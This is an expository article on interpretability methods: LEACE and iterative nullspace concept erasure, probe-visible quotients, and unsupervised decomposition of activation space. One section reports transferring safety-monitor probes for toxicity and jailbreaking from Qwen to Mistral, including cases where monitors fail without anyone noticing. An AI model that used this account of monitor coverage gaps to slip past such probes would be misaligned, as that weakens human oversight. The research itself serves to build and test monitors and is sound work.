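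With more than two classes, the cross-covariance is a matrix C with one column per class. Replacing each activation h by Ph + c, for a matrix P and a constant vector c, changes C to PC. Erasure succeeds exactly when P sends every column of C to zero, so the researcher needs only the span of the columns, not a particular basis. For two classes the span is a line. For 18 parts of speech it has at most 17 dimensions, because the columns sum to zero.

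Many matrices P meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the one that changes the activations least on average. For two classes, the formula reduces to

h ← h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the activations and δ = μ₁ − μ₀. The filter w measures how much to remove, and the pattern δ gives the direction in which to move the activation. In the example above, with μ = 0, LEACE turns (2, 1) into (0.9, 1), while projecting out δ gives (0, 1). LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second predicts. If the classes are equally common, the average squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary projection. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same map is the best one for every inner product, so the choice doesn't depend on the coordinates in which the network happens to be written.

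### Damage from erasing too much

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations of BERT, an early transformer, on short biographies. A classifier's accuracy in predicting each person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised its accuracy to 78.1 percent but widened the gap to 0.158. In a similar experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, 300 rounds of their method lowered accuracy from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

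Iterative nullspace projection and LEACE can lead to different conclusions about a model. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse it predicted missing words. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, yet probes could still detect parts of speech better than chance. This method did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions, did the most at layer 11. The damage at layer 6 may therefore come more from the other dimensions that iterative nullspace projection removed than from the loss of parts of speech.

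They also erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the erasure one layer at a time, in order, because erasing at one layer changes the activations at the next. The table shows prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier method that also blocks every linear probe, but it doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates or restore the mean.

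| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Removing random subspaces of the same size | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues interpret the increases under LEACE as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. Using SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance. LEACE may exaggerate it too, since both Pythia models in the table did worse after erasure than guessing from token frequencies.

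### Information that survives linear erasure

A non-linear probe can still separate two groups whose means are equal. If the men's activations are −1 and 1 and the women's are −2 and 2, both groups have a mean of zero, but squaring the activations separates them. After the 35 rounds on GloVe, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. A different non-linear classifier did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

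Information can also remain within groups. Suppose 80 percent of the women in a dataset and 20 percent of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. Being a woman adds (1, 0) to the activation, and being a nurse adds (0, 1). The means for women and men then differ by (1, 0.6), because the two groups have different jobs. Removing this direction leaves one coordinate, h₂ − 0.6h₁:

| | Women | Men |
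|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1 |
| Surgeons | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The averages match, so no linear probe can detect gender in the dataset as a whole. But anyone who knows a person's profession can still determine their gender. Professions have also become harder to tell apart, since a female nurse is now only 0.4 away from a male surgeon. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated that gender information could remain within professions, so in their experiments on biographies they trained each round's probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

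He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a concept and a task label are statistically associated. Any method that blocks linear probes for the concept both overall and within each task group must also remove all linear information about the task. In their chest X-rays, 88 percent of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without a tube. After LEACE had erased the tube concept from the activations, a classifier that used only those activations detected the tube less well than a guess based on the diagnosis. Yet the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

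Their alternative removes only the differences within each group, which in the example means removing (1, 0). Linear prediction of the diagnosis regained most of the accuracy it had lost with LEACE, while a similar amount of information about the tube remained within groups. Both guarantees are exact only for the data used to fit the eraser.

In the example, the erased line runs along (1, 0.6), and about a quarter of its squared length comes from the difference in professions, so it would be wrong to call it the gender direction. If a concept has more than two classes, the erased subspace can have two or more dimensions, and its individual axes then depend on an arbitrary choice of basis.

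### What a set of probes ignores

Lee and Kondor apply similar reasoning to a set of linear probes whose weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W. They call the null space of W the probe-invisible subspace. In the probe-visible quotient, two activations are the same point if they differ only by a vector in that subspace.

For the probes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activations (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, −5) are the same point in the quotient, because both have scores of 3 and 1. The probes (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) give the same quotient, since they span the same plane.

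Suppose that every score computed by a linear combination of model 1's probes also comes from some linear combination of model 2's, for every input, and the reverse is also true. Choose k independent scores c₁, …, c_k that generate all the others, and describe each input x by the list (c₁(x), …, c_k(x)). Both models give the same list, even if their activations have different numbers of dimensions. Within each model, the list determines a point in the quotient, and the point determines the list. Both quotients are therefore copies of the same k-dimensional space. (Lee and Kondor also assume that no nonzero combination of probes gives zero on every input.)

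For example, suppose the first model's activation is (3, 1, 2) and the second model's activation for the same input is (4, 1). The second model's probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) give scores c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 1, matching the first model's. A new probe that computes 2c₁ − c₂ has weights (2, −1, 0) in the first model and (2, −3) in the second, and gives 5 in both. Identical outputs would align the whole final-layer activations, but this argument requires only that the scores match.

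### Moving safety monitors from Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor tested the idea with 11 probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, covering toxicity, jailbreaking, sentiment and several kinds of harmful content. They ran the source and target models on the same set of about 21,000 texts and fitted a linear map between the target's activations and the source's quotient, without using any labels from the target model.

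The table gives the same kind of detection score as AXBENCH, where 0.5 is chance. The control is a copy of Qwen-7B with random weights. For the last two columns, Lee and Kondor removed the concept's probe and rebuilt the quotient from the other ten. The in-span fraction is the share of the removed probe's squared weight-vector length that lies in the span of those ten.

| Concept | Qwen-7B | Mistral-7B | Random control | Mistral-7B, own probe removed | In-span fraction |
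|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.490 | 0.001 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.181 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.757 | 0.019 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.922 | 0.170 |

The toxicity monitor did about as well as a new probe that was trained on 500 labelled examples from Mistral and scored 0.912. Lee and Kondor also had Mistral write eight answers to each prompt and used the transferred monitors to choose the least risky answer. Harmful compliance fell from 73.8 to 58.4 percent, while the model refused 5.0 percent of harmless requests.

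Sentiment shows the expected coverage failure. The other ten probes hardly overlapped with it, so without its own probe the monitor was no better than chance. Mapping the full activation instead of the quotient still gave 0.972, since that method doesn't depend on which probes are in the set. Lee and Kondor consider this a disadvantage because the method doesn't reveal when a concept lies outside the set. They count a "silent failure" when a concept has an in-span fraction below 0.05 but full-state transfer scores at least 0.75 on all three target models, which happened for 5 of 21 concepts. The term is odd because these monitors worked, but the risk is that nobody would have known this without labels from the target model.

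The results for jailbreaking are harder to explain. The jailbreaking probe was in the set, so it had full coverage, but it transferred worst. Removing it from the set and using only the part of its weights within the span of the other probes raised the score to 0.922, which Lee and Kondor attribute to correlations with toxicity and harmful content. The in-span fraction was therefore misleading in both cases, since it was higher when transfer was poor than when it was good.

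The in-span fraction also depends on the coordinates. If the set contains only the probe (1, 0), the weight vector (1, 1) has an in-span fraction of 0.5. After the change of coordinates diag(2, 1), the vectors become (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), and the fraction falls to 0.2. Only a fraction of 1 is sure to stay the same. The share of the new score's variance that the existing scores can predict does not depend on the coordinates.

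Transfer also depends on the texts used for alignment. When Lee and Kondor aligned Qwen-7B with the smaller Qwen-3B using only film reviews, sentiment transferred at 0.966 but toxicity at only 0.596. Film reviews presumably vary too little in toxicity to determine that part of the map. Adding near-copies of existing probes made no difference, while replacing probes with near-copies of others reduced the average score on Mistral from 0.888 to as low as 0.848. We would expect this if transfer depends on the span of the probes rather than their number.

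Successful transfer shows that a linear probe can produce similar scores from Qwen and Mistral. It does not show that the models have the same toxicity feature, or that either model uses it. The axes that Lee and Kondor's software uses for the quotient depend on the lengths of the probes' weight vectors and the angles between them, so the axes don't correspond to particular concepts.

### Dividing the space without labels

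Erasure and probe transfer both start from labels. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, instead assume that features come in groups, with at most one feature in each group active at a time. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". They expect a model to store each group in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

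Suppose one group has three possible directions in the horizontal plane and another has two along the vertical axis. When we project the activations onto the horizontal plane, they all lie on three lines, so most have a close neighbour. If we instead project them onto a vertical plane that mixes the groups, they spread out and neighbours are further apart. Neighbor distance minimization rotates the activation space and divides the new coordinates into blocks. It looks for the rotation that minimises the average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block. If two blocks remain strongly dependent, it merges them.

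Rotating the coordinates within a block leaves all these distances unchanged. The method can therefore identify subspaces at best, and the individual coordinates within them are arbitrary.

Huang and Hahn tested whether each of five known pieces of information in GPT-2 Small was concentrated in one subspace. Four of them, including the previous word and the position of the repeated name, came from the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. The fifth was the last two digits of a year, from a task in which the model must name a later year. They patched one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the effects were distributed. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the total effect. The table averages their results over the five tests.

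| Method | Raw effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components (better of two versions) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The new method and the sparse autoencoder clusters had almost equal raw effects. The new method's advantage appears after adjusting for the subspaces' size or variance. This adjustment is reasonable, because a large subspace can have a large effect simply by containing more of the activation. However, Huang and Hahn chose the method's settings by its performance on these same tests, so its scores are probably somewhat too high.

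They also examined which inputs gave similar activations within each subspace. At one layer of GPT-2, separate subspaces encoded the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. They then gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that falsely stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and asked for the field of his prize. Without intervention, the model repeated the false answer about 60 percent of the time. When they patched a 256-dimensional subspace with activations from a prompt about an invented person, for whom the model had no stored knowledge, it always repeated the answer in the prompt. Patching the same subspace from a prompt that disrupted only the earlier statement had no such effect. A separate 64-dimensional subspace mainly affected the use of information from the prompt.

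These results support treating some subspaces as units with distinct roles. They don't show that the model's features are actually divided this way, because the method returns perpendicular blocks for any set of activations, whether or not the features form such groups. The blocks start with at least 32 dimensions, so a small variable such as sentiment may share a block with unrelated information. Huang and Hahn also found no clear interpretation for some of the smaller subspaces.
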